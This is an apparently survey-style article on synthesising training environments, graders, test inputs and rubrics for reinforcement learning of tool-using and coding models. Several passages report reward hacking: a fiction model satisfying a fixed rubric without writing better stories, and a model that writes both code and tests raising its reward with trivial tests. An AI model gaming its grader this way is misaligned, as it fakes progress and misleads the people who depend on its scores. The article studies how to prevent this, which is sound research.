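*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts from written descriptions of tools. A model at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab designs a database structure and the code for each tool. It then draws a graph with an arrow from one tool to another if the first tool's output can serve as the second's input. Random walks through the graph give sequences of tool calls. The model merges sequences to combine several requirements in one task and inserts reasoning steps, such as adding up the prices that an earlier call returned.

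The model then fills in the data and writes a request to match the sequence. A script runs the sequence and saves the resulting database as the correct final state. An attempt scores 1 if it ends in exactly that state and 0 otherwise.

Cai and colleagues built 10 environments with 1,078 tasks. They used them to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, again with imitation before reinforcement learning. Its τ²-bench score rose from 58.8 to 74.8 on retail tasks, from 58 to 62 on airline tasks and from 26.3 to 76.3 on telecoms tasks. These are large gains from so few environments, but they class the benchmark as close to the training tasks. They also report gains on a Chinese-language test with unfamiliar tools.

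Exact comparison can reject a correct attempt because it created an order with a different random number. *ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the database columns into three groups. Its grader ignores generated identifiers and optional fields, requires an exact match for critical data such as quantities and times, and accepts different wording in descriptive text.

Tu and colleagues, from Nanjing University and the delivery company Meituan, also allow for the model straying from the reference solution during training. If the database held only the records that the solution needs, any other search would come back empty, and the model couldn't learn from exploring. They therefore add data for neighbouring tools in the graph, along with irrelevant records as distractors. They also test each tool on prepared data. A tool passes if it makes the expected change or correctly refuses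 a bad input. Otherwise, its code goes back for repair.

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) takes this idea furthest. It describes a system built at Amazon that first writes a blueprint specifying the solution, the data the solution requires and the grading criteria. The system then writes the data and the final question. In the paper's main example, a purchasing manager asks, in effect, whether the Asia-Pacific suppliers are really performing well enough this quarter.

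The blueprint, not the question, defines "well enough". The model in training must find the right deliveries in an 800-row table, compute the share that arrived on time and compare it with a threshold in a separate table of company policies. The answer is that 78 of 96 deliveries arrived on time, or 81.25%, which is below the required 90%.

AutoGym then adds traps that can lead a model to a wrong answer. Eight deliveries carry the right region label but now belong to another region, and twelve use a retired product label. A second policy sets an 85% threshold for a different measure. The table also shows only 50 rows at a time, so a model that reads only the first page would miss nearly half of the 96 deliveries. AutoGym computes the correct answer by running the solution on the finished data, and a separate check confirms that no other answer is equally defensible.

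Noronha and colleagues compared the difficulty of these tasks with that of others that used the same seven tools. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each task eight times, and called a task easy if the model's average score was at least 0.8 and hard if it was below 0.3. Of the tasks made with Agent World Model's method, 90% were easy, compared with 66% of those that human experts wrote and 51% of those from AutoGym's harder setting. In that setting, 39% of the tasks were hard, down from 57% before repairs, so some of the apparent difficulty had come from broken tasks.

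Generating 50 AutoGym tasks costs $100 to $200, or $2 to $4 per task, far more than EnvScaler's six cents. There is little evidence so far on whether the extra difficulty is worth the price. Noronha and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on a different set of AutoGym tasks and report a clear training signal, but leave larger-scale training for future work.

### Contest problems as practice in using tools

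*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and ByteDance, starts with programming-contest problems that already have correct solutions, rather than with an invented business. A model breaks each solution into small functions and turns them into tools. The model in training has to solve the problem by calling these tools instead of writing a program.

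One such problem is to find the number closest to a target in a sorted list. The model in training can't see the list, so it uses three tools. One gives the list's length and the target, another returns the number at a chosen position, and the third submits the answer. Suppose the hidden list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and the target is 8. The model might look up the third number, find 9, check the two numbers before it and submit 9. The score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

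To check that the tools are sufficient, a model writes ten programs that try to solve the problem using only those tools. Du and colleagues keep the environment if at least one program passes every test. They also discard environments with fewer than four tools, tasks that need fewer than 10 or more than 256 tool calls, and tasks that a 32-billion-parameter model solves more than once in four attempts. This leaves 13,000 environments and more than 80,000 tasks, which average 44 steps.

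Reinforcement learning on these tasks, which look nothing like office work, improved the 32-billion-parameter model's scores on other benchmarks. Its score rose from 41.4 to 54.4 on τ-bench's shop tasks, from 26.8 to 31.2 on its airline tasks, and from 66.8 to 80.8 on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Du and colleagues noticed that the trained model planned several steps ahead before acting.

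In their comparison of training methods, the environments were more useful for practice than as a source of worked solutions. Across six held-out tests, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 42.3 to 49.6, and imitating a stronger model raised it to 47.9. Imitating the programs' own solutions lowered it to 41.3, although it more than doubled the score on CodeGym-style tasks.

| System | Starting material | Environments | Tasks | What the grader checks |
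|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | 1,000 | 10,000 | Transcript and changes in the database |
| EnvScaler | Existing tool-use tasks | 191 | about 7,000 | Share of final-state checks passed |
| AutoForge | Tool descriptions | 10 | 1,078 | Exact match with the correct final state |
| CodeGym | Contest problems | 13,000 | over 80,000 | Submitted answer |

### Websites with pages and buttons

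Agent World Model deliberately leaves out clicking and page navigation. For a model that has to operate a browser, the builder must also generate a site the model can see. Li and colleagues describe two ways to do this. InfiniteWeb generates working websites from short specifications, together with tasks and graders. AutoWebWorld represents a site as a finite state machine, a complete list of the states the site can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. A program can then list the possible routes through the site and check whether an attempt followed a valid one.

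*AutoEnv* (2025) separates an environment's rules from its appearance. One layer of code defines the rules, a second controls how much of the current state the model can see, and a third presents that information as text or images. The same rules can therefore appear in very different forms, which gives a builder some variety with little extra work. But changing the appearance doesn't teach the model a new procedure, and AutoEnv's 36 environments are simple games such as mazes.

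### What model developers have published

DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model is the best-known account from a leading developer. It describes an automated pipeline for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, finding a trip plan that satisfies a dozen restrictions may take a long search, but a short program can check a finished plan against each one. Wang and colleagues say the pipeline produced thousands of executable environments and note that DeepSeek released neither the pipeline nor the environments. The same is true of an earlier Alibaba pipeline, which used its environments only to produce examples for models to imitate.

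By late 2026, published methods had moved on to tasks that span several services, a step Wang and colleagues had listed as future work. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) links generated environments through shared records and policies, so a change in one can affect what the model must do in another. It also uses software that other people wrote. In that software, a model first explores the system to find possible outcomes, then writes a task around one of them.

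The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model for scientific work, describes a graph that its developers built from records of real tool use. The graph has three kinds of link between consecutive calls. The first call may supply data that the second needs, change an object that the second uses, or fail and lead to a different tool that succeeds. The pipeline walks through the graph until it reaches a target number of calls and environments, then builds a task from the route. Because the links come from real use, they include failures and retries that a model inventing a workflow might leave out.

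### Code or a model that plays the world

A simpler way to create an environment is to have a second language model simulate the tools instead of writing software for them. When the model in training calls a tool, the second model reads the call and the history so far, then generates a plausible response.

A language model can simulate any tool that someone can describe, including the search engines and news sites that Agent World Model had to exclude. Code environments are also tidier than real software. Song and colleagues note that theirs lack network delays and realistic error patterns.

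The main weakness of using a language model to simulate an environment is inconsistency. In an environment built in code, a cancelled order stays cancelled because the database records it. A language model has to keep track of the cancellation itself, and twenty calls later it may list the order as active. The model in training then gets a low score because of the simulator's mistake.

Tu and colleagues list cheap execution among the advantages of simulated worlds, while Wang and colleagues call them expensive. Simulated worlds are cheap to set up, but every response from the simulation needs another call to a language model. Wang and colleagues use 1,024 attempts of up to 20 turns each, which could mean about 20,000 calls per training step.

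Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same tasks and tools. In the simulated version, GPT-5 generated the responses. The last column of the table gives their results for code environments in which the judge saw only the transcript.

| Benchmark | Model size | Untrained | Simulated by GPT-5 | Code | Code, transcript-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4 billion | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 | 51.9 |
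| | 8 billion | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| | 14 billion | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 65.4 |
| τ²-bench | 4 billion | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 | 15.7 |
| | 8 billion | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 26.4 |
| | 14 billion | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 | 31.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4 billion | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| | 8 billion | 6.7 | 6.2 | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| | 14 billion | 8.4 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 10.6 |

Code environments with the full grader did better in all nine comparisons, although the smallest margin, 6.7 against 6.2, was only one task out of 179. Training in the simulated world made the model worse in four cases.

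The advantage of code environments over simulated ones may come more from giving the grader reliable evidence than from giving the model consistent responses during training. Wang and colleagues credit consistency, but in their own results, when the judge saw only the transcript, code environments beat simulated ones four times, lost four times and tied once. A simulated world has no database to inspect, so its grader presumably had only the transcript too.

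The experiment also couldn't test the main attraction of simulated worlds, because both versions had the same tools. Variety does seem to matter. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, found that as the amount of training data grows, adding more varied tools and databases becomes more useful than adding tasks. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report, warns that varied but unrealistic environments teach behaviour that fails with real tools, while a few realistic ones teach a narrow set of workflows.

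Many builders combine the two approaches, using code for the software and a language model for the people. The simulated customers reintroduce some of the inconsistency that code removes. Cai and colleagues used a model to find attempts that failed because the customer gave wrong information or left something out, and excluded them from training. Without this step, scores began to decline late in training. Simulated customers can also distort tests. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the customer in τ²-bench, their finished model's telecoms score rose from 76.3 to 90.4 with no further training.

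## How does a model write the grader itself?

Even a convincing environment is useless for training if its grader gives the wrong scores. A grader can pass a wrong attempt (*false acceptance*) or fail a right one (*false rejection*). Researchers can measure both errors fairly exactly for programming-contest problems, because contest sites have already judged many submitted programs right or wrong. Checking whether a grader has scored a short story or a piece of medical advice correctly is much harder. Models now write graders for all of these, most reliably when the builder can check the grader against something the model didn't write, such as a known solution.

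### Test inputs for programming contests

To solve a programming contest problem, an entrant writes a program that reads an input and prints the right output within a time limit. Contest sites publish their problems, and correct solutions are easy to find, but most sites keep their tests secret. A model can write replacement tests. Running a known solution on each input produces the expected output, so the model doesn't have to work it out. The hard part is finding inputs that obey the problem's rules and make wrong programs fail.

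*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for the sum of the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A slow program retraces the whole path for each point. It finishes in time on a random tree because the paths are short, but it times out on a single chain of 100,000 points, which takes about 5 billion steps. Random inputs will almost never include such a chain.

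The team had GPT-4o produce inputs in several ways:

- It wrote ten small inputs directly.
- It wrote a program that generates random inputs, including large ones. If a problem's answer is a category such as yes or no, it wrote one generator per answer so that the tests covered both.
- It described several flawed programs, worked out when each would fail or run too slowly, and wrote a generator for each of those cases.

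GPT-4o also wrote a validity checker, a function that rejects any input that breaks the problem's rules. The team then ran up to eight human-written solutions on the remaining inputs and required two to agree on more than 90% of the outputs. About a quarter of the problems accept answers in more than one form, such as the same set in a different order, so GPT-4o wrote a comparison function for each of those problems. The work cost 23 cents per problem, and the collection, HardTests, covers 26,600 problems.

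To measure the errors, He and colleagues compared the tests' verdicts with official ones. The table also shows TACO, an older collection whose inputs a model wrote directly.

| Who wrote the programs | Correct programs rejected, TACO | Correct programs rejected, HardTests | Accepted programs that were wrong, TACO | Accepted programs that were wrong, HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.0% | 8.3% | 39.0% | 20.8% |
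| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 3.5% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| People | 19.2% | 7.0% | 18.5% | 20.9% |

The last two columns depend partly on how many of the programs were wrong to begin with, so they are not false acceptance rates. On the hardest problems, which the 7-billion-parameter model rarely solved, 44% of the programs that passed HardTests were wrong, compared with 82% for TACO.

With only the directly written inputs, 58% of the small model's accepted programs were wrong. Adding the random generators reduced this to 35%, and adding the inputs designed to break flawed programs reduced it to 21%. HardTests had no such advantage on programs that people wrote. He and colleagues point out that models write programs that are too slow more often than people do, and large inputs catch these. Time-outs accounted for 30% of the models' wrong programs and 15% of people's.

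### Repairing an existing collection

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tests in CodeContests, a widely used training collection. Most of the original tests had been made by altering existing inputs, which often broke the problem's rules. Only 67% of the 1.18 million tests generated this way were valid. *CodeHacker* (2026) found that 71% were valid in a sample of 2,000 problems.

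An invalid input can make a correct program crash or print nonsense. Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million human submissions through the tests for 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. A model training on such a problem would almost never receive a reward, even for a correct program.

In the new system, one agent writes a program that generates test inputs and about 20 commands for running it, and another writes the validity checker. When an input fails, the validity checker reports which rule it broke, and the first agent revises its program. A third agent writes an answer checker for problems with several right answers, since the old collection had no such checkers. The system added an average of 98 tests per problem, and the number of problems whose tests correctly judged at least 90% of both correct and incorrect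 submissions nearly doubled.

Removing invalid inputs mainly reduces false rejection. After *CodeHacker* filtered them out of the original tests, the false rejection rate was only 1% on problems with a single right answer, but the tests still accepted about 24% of wrong programs, which take harder inputs to catch. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports a false acceptance rate of 10.7% for the largest version of CodeContests+. It reached 9.1% by repeatedly revising tests in response to feedback, with a false rejection rate of 10.6%.

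Better tests improved training a little in both projects. When Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the new tests instead of the old ones, its score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, rose from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. The comparison slightly favours the new tests, because the team trained on problems where those tests had proved accurate.

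He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 problems and tested it on 105 others. Its success rate on a single try was 38.5% before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% with HardTests. The chance of at least one success in ten tries rose from 56% to 57% with TACO and to 65% with HardTests. With only 105 problems, the small single-try drop after training with TACO's weaker tests could be chance.

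### Training a model to write tests

Without special training, the models of mid-2025 were poor at writing tests that expose faults in programs. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), GPT-4.1's tests exposed 36.5% of the faults, and only 20.9% of those that made a program too slow. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to improve this skill, which requires a separate score for the model that writes the tests.

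If the reward counts every correct test, a model can earn full marks by writing trivial ones. In the earlier pagination example, the empty-list test is correct but misses the bug.

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one model to write both programs and tests. In the first stage, a test scores 1 if the reference solution passes it and the model hasn't copied it from the problem statement. The second stage begins once about 75% of the tests are correct. A test then scores 1 only if the reference solution passes it and a particular wrong program fails it. The wrong programs come from the model's own recent attempts, so it is trained to catch its current mistakes. Starting with the stricter rule doesn't work well, because a weak model almost never earns a reward.

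In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) score each test by how much its result reveals about a program's quality. They run every test on 16 candidate programs and record what share of a trusted test set each program passes. They then compute the mutual information between the test's result and that share, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose eight programs pass six of seven trusted tests and the other eight pass two. A new test that accepts the first group and rejects the second gives one bit of information, the most a pass-or-fail result can carry, while a test that all 16 pass gives none. A test that accepts only the worse group also gives one bit, so they set the reward to zero unless better programs are more likely to pass.

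This method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five coding benchmarks from 30.2% to 35.9%. An earlier system that also trained one model in both roles reached 34.5%.

When one model writes both the code and the tests, and can see the code it is testing, it can raise its own reward by writing easy tests. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training two models with opposed rewards. The programmer scores higher when its code passes more tests. Half of the tester's reward is for valid tests, and half is for tests that the programmer's code fails. Rewarding validity alone led the tester to settle on trivial tests, and rewarding only failures made training unstable.

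They also used the trained tester's output as a fixed test set. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 56.8% on three benchmarks, against 56.2% with the original tests and 55.4% with tests from an untrained tester. The original tests come from KodCode. The paper describes them as human-annotated, but He and colleagues list KodCode among collections whose problems, solutions and tests were all written by models, so the result is weak evidence that generated tests can match human ones. *ATGen* (2025) also found that a trained tester was more useful than an untrained one. With the untrained tester, the programmer's progress stalled.

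All three of the 2026 methods need a reference solution or trusted tests during training, so they can extend existing evidence about what is correct but can't replace it.

### Scoring an answer with a rubric

Some tasks have a checkable answer but also involve judgement. AutoGym's grader for the supplier question accepts any on-time rate within one percentage point of the correct figure. Noronha and colleagues also list checks on the method, such as whether the model applied three filters at once. Such checks could penalise a model that reached the same result another way.

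Advice, explanations and essays often have no single correct answer, so developers use rubrics. The standard formula is a weighted sum of the satisfied criteria, divided by the total weight:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each *w* is a criterion's weight, and each *c* is 1 if a judge model decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between rubrics of different lengths.

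*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, uses this formula. One of its questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the full deficit is 780 milliequivalents, but a doctor should start with about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The table scores two invented answers, using shortened versions of the published criteria and the weights used in training. Answer A calculates 780 correctly but recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 and explains the danger, but shows no calculation.

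| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's figures accurately | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Says the deficit calls for cautious treatment | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids the mistake of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
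| **Score** | **5.3 in total** | **1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

Answer B scores higher, but answer A, which is dangerous, still earns a third of the marks. If a lenient judge also gave credit for A's working, A's score would rise to 0.45, almost equal to B's.

### What training with rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions, giving them a reference answer for each question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

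A smaller experiment used about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, for training and 1,000 others for testing. The judge gave a single overall rating in every case.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
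| A doctor-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics were about as useful as the doctors' rubrics when the model had a good answer to work from. Without one, they were hardly better than showing the judge the reference answer directly.

The weights contributed little. In the main experiments, the best results came from having the judge read the whole rubric and choose one rating from 1 to 10, without the formula. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about likely mistakes made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty predicting which mistakes will matter.

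GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so some of the gain may come from learning that judge's preferences. However, rubric training also beat direct ratings by up to a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining rubrics with checkable answers can work better than either alone.

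### Revising the rubric during training

A model can learn to satisfy a fixed rubric without giving better answers. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, saw this when they trained a small model to write fiction. Its training reward rose almost to the maximum, but its stories did not steadily improve in comparisons with the original model's. When they trained on one criterion at a time, such as a coherent plot, performance on that criterion kept rising, but the stories' overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

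The solution is to add a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. People still write the criteria, but a frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories on each one. A story's reward is based on how often it wins.

The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, the method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed general rubric and 13.5% for rubrics specific to each question. The pairwise comparisons seem to explain most of the gain in fiction. In medicine, where the criteria are more factual, adding criteria gradually accounted for most of the gain.

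Other systems have a model revise the criteria. *RARE* (2026) replaces a criterion once it no longer separates good answers from bad ones, and keeps the maximum score the same so that rewards remain comparable. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the trained model's errors to rewrite criteria and change their weights. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric-writer alongside the model it grades.

*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such revisions respond only to tricks the model has already used. It simulates attempts to exploit a rubric before training begins and repairs the weaknesses it finds. This seems sensible, but the simulation may miss tricks that emerge over a thousand steps of training, so a developer would probably want to keep revising the rubric during training as well.

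### Does a grader inherit its author's blind spots?

A model that misunderstands a task will presumably write a grader with the same misunderstanding. For example, Gunjal and colleagues published a rubric for a question that asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word is apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", but the rubric-writer repeated it and made explaining it an important criterion, so a model that questioned the term could lose marks.

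In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), a model that had to predict a test's expected output itself was right 75.6% of the time on one set of problems and 70.8% on a harder one. Running a known solution to get the output avoids most of those errors. It doesn't help if the model overlooks one of the problem's rules when writing a validity checker, and the CodeContests+ team had no automatic way to catch that mistake. Tests written by people can miss bugs too. Code-A1's tester tried a list with many repeated numbers and found a bug in a program that had passed the original tests.

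Rubrics can be checked against expert judgment. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges pairs of medical answers, one approved by a practitioner and the other a deliberately altered version. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and small judges benefited most. Rubrics made without reference answers helped less. However, deliberate alterations may be easier to spot than the flaws in a model's natural answers. In fiction, expert opinion is itself a rough standard. Motwani and colleagues cite agreement of about 0.6 between experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

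A model with limited ability can still write a useful grader if it is better at recognising good work than producing it. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having a model write several stories and pick the best through pairwise comparisons. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, preferred the chosen story to a single random one more than half the time, even when the model chose from only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. However, GPT-5.2 may share some of these models' preferences because it is also a model.

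Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 programs for each programming problem, along with its own tests, and choose the program that passed the most tests. Before the researchers trained the model further, this raised its LiveCodeBench score from 28.6% to 43.0%. Choosing with the few public tests that came with each problem raised it to 46.0%.

They also worked out when this kind of selection is reliable. Let α be the chance that a generated test is wrong, and δ the chance that a test is right and catches a given wrong program. If δ is greater than α for every wrong program, and at least one of the *N* candidates is correct, then with *K* independent tests the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

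(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

With 32 candidates and a gap of 0.3 between δ and α, 200 tests bring the chance of choosing a wrong program below 0.4%. This no longer holds if the model misreads the problem in the same way when writing programs and tests, because its tests will then reject the right program and accept the wrong one. In that case, adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely.

A weak model may be barely better at checking programs than at writing them. On TACO's problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 5.6% on a single try and 5.8% when it used its own tests to choose among 16 programs. After Xu and colleagues trained it to write both programs and tests, it solved 12.3% on a single try and 20.5% when it used its tests to choose.

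## Can the tasks be made to keep pace with the model that learns from them?

Even with perfect graders, a fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as the model improves. Builders can discard tasks that don't suit the current model, rewrite them, or train the task generator to produce better ones.

### Filtering and rewriting by pass rate

The simplest method is to have the current model attempt each new task several times and keep the tasks with mixed results. This can discard most of the generated tasks. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had one model plant bugs in real repositories and another try four times to fix each one. Of 63 groups of attempts, 47 contained only failures and 3 only successes, so 79% provided no training signal. The useful groups also came from just a few of the original issues, and filtering can't make up for a lack of variety in the generated tasks.

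*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the pass rate to decide how to rewrite a task. It starts with 100 command-line tasks and chooses among six kinds of rewrite for each one. The new version can be harder, easier or just different, and can deepen the original or branch out from it. The system assumes that a deeper rewrite shifts the pass rate by 25 percentage points and a broader one by about 16, then picks the rewrite with a predicted pass rate closest to 50%. If the model solves a task 80% of the time, the system would choose the deeper, harder version, whose predicted pass rate is 55%. A model rewrites the instruction, data, reference solution, tests and container together, and the system keeps the result only if the new solution passes the new tests.

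The team used GRPO to train a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters on 100 of these tasks. Its score rose from 40.0% to 49.2% on one version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and from 23.0% to 29.4% on another. The best fixed recipes reached 46.8% and 27.3% with the same number of tasks, so most of the gain didn't depend on choosing the right rewrite. The team measured pass rates only once, so the method fits the tasks to the model as it was before training.

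A pass rate doesn't show which skill a failing model lacks. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, April 2026) looks for missing skills by comparing a model's failed and successful attempts. An analysis model lists recurring skills, then marks which skills each attempt needed and which it showed. The system selects a skill for training if at least 10% of failed attempts lacked it and its error rate was at least 20 percentage points higher in failures than in successes. The comparison with successes helps exclude apparent weaknesses caused by ambiguous tasks or labelling mistakes.

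On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the system found four such skills, including searching structured records and checking an action's preconditions. Another model wrote an environment for each skill, with the same kinds of tools and rules as the benchmark. The Stanford team then trained four small sets of extra weights for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one per skill, and had the model choose which set to use for each task.

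The model's score on the airline and shop tasks rose from 32.9% to 47.0%. It reached 37.8% when trained directly in the benchmark's own environment and 38.4% when trained in Agent World Model's general-purpose environments. Much of the advantage came from keeping the skills separate, since a single set of weights trained on all four environments reached only 40.9%. Kang and colleagues diagnosed the weaknesses from failures on the benchmark itself, so the result is stronger evidence that targeted practice helps with a known job than that it improves general ability.

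### Rewarding the generator for difficulty

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model both to propose tasks and to solve them, whereas Envs-FORGE and TRACE don't train the generator. Each task consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. The model must predict the output, find an input that produces the output, or write the program. A Python interpreter runs the code to check the tasks and the answers.

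The solver scores 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer scores 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75, and a task solved in six of eight earns 0.25.

The method used no outside training tasks. It raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 10.9 points and that of the model's coding variant by 15.2, although both practised only on code. Across mathematics and coding, the best version beat earlier models trained on human-selected examples by an average of 1.8 points. Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved overall by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

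R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced later in 2025, doesn't need a program to check the answers. It trains two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) explains that each copy stays frozen while the other trains. The solver answers a question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the challenger's reward, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives it, is

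1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The challenger, the model that writes the questions, gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers to a question agree. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, alternated five steps of challenger training with ten steps of solver training. The solver's accuracy fell sharply whenever a new batch of questions arrived, so the challenger was adapting to the solver.

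### Planting bugs for itself to repair

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues at Meta, 2025) applies the idea to whole repositories. One model plays both roles under different instructions. The model starts with a container that holds a project and its dependencies, but no bug reports or command for running the tests.

As the bug-setter, the model works out how to run the tests, removes or reverts code so that some of them fail, and then weakens the tests to hide the damage. As the repairer, it sees the test requirements that the bug-setter removed and must change the code to meet them. Scripts check every bug. One script restores each altered file in turn and rejects the bug if any file is irrelevant to the failures. Failed repairs become new bugs for the model to attempt.

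The repairer scores 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The bug-setter scores −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for one that the repairer always or never fixes. For any other bug, it scores 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the repairer's success rate. The table compares the bug-setter's reward with the two earlier rewards. For R-Zero, the first column is the number of answers that match the most common one.

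| Successes in eight attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Bug-setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.35 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |

Wei and colleagues calculate that the bug-setter's best target is a success rate of about 20%. It shouldn't aim for extremely hard bugs, because all eight attempts would often fail.

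Over 150 training steps, a 32-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 public tasks. Throughout the run, it improved steadily and outscored a version trained in the same containers with human-written or human-selected bug reports and tests.

The model did nearly as well when the team rewarded every valid bug equally as when they rewarded bugs of the right difficulty. They suspect that a single noisy success rate tells the bug-setter too little about what makes a bug hard. Continuing to create bugs mattered more, since a model that only repaired bugs saved from earlier runs did worse. The instructions also mattered. When the team simply asked for a bug, the model settled into one-line changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove code or undo past changes produced more useful bugs.

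Liang and colleagues added a second model as a teacher. If the student fails every attempt at a bug but the teacher succeeds at least half the time, the student imitates the teacher's repairs. The student then tries again, and reinforcement learning uses the bugs that the student fixes in some attempts but not others, if the teacher still does better on them. The bug-setter scores 1 for a bug that qualifies for either kind of training and loses up to 1 for an invalid one.

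The team started with 101 real issues and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The model's SWE-bench Pro score rose from 27.7% to 31.7%, and its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 11.0% to 17.2%. The team's own version of Meta's method, without a teacher, reached 29.1% and 13.1%. The gains soon levelled off. More rounds brought the SWE-bench Pro score only to 32.0%, or 33.3% when the team started with 1,000 issues. The larger set didn't help on Terminal-Bench, where the model scored 16.1% with it and 17.5% with the smaller set.

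### Regret: the difference a hint makes

A success rate of zero doesn't show whether a task is hard or impossible. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with hints. One model alternates between designing environments and acting in them. As the designer, it writes a complete Python environment and a hint that suggests a strategy without giving the answer. The designer's *regret* is the model's average score with the hint minus its average score without it.

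Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss 0, and the model makes 16 attempts with the hint and 16 without:

| Environment | Wins with hint | Wins without hint | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 16 | 16 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |
| Within reach | 14 | 8 | 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38 |
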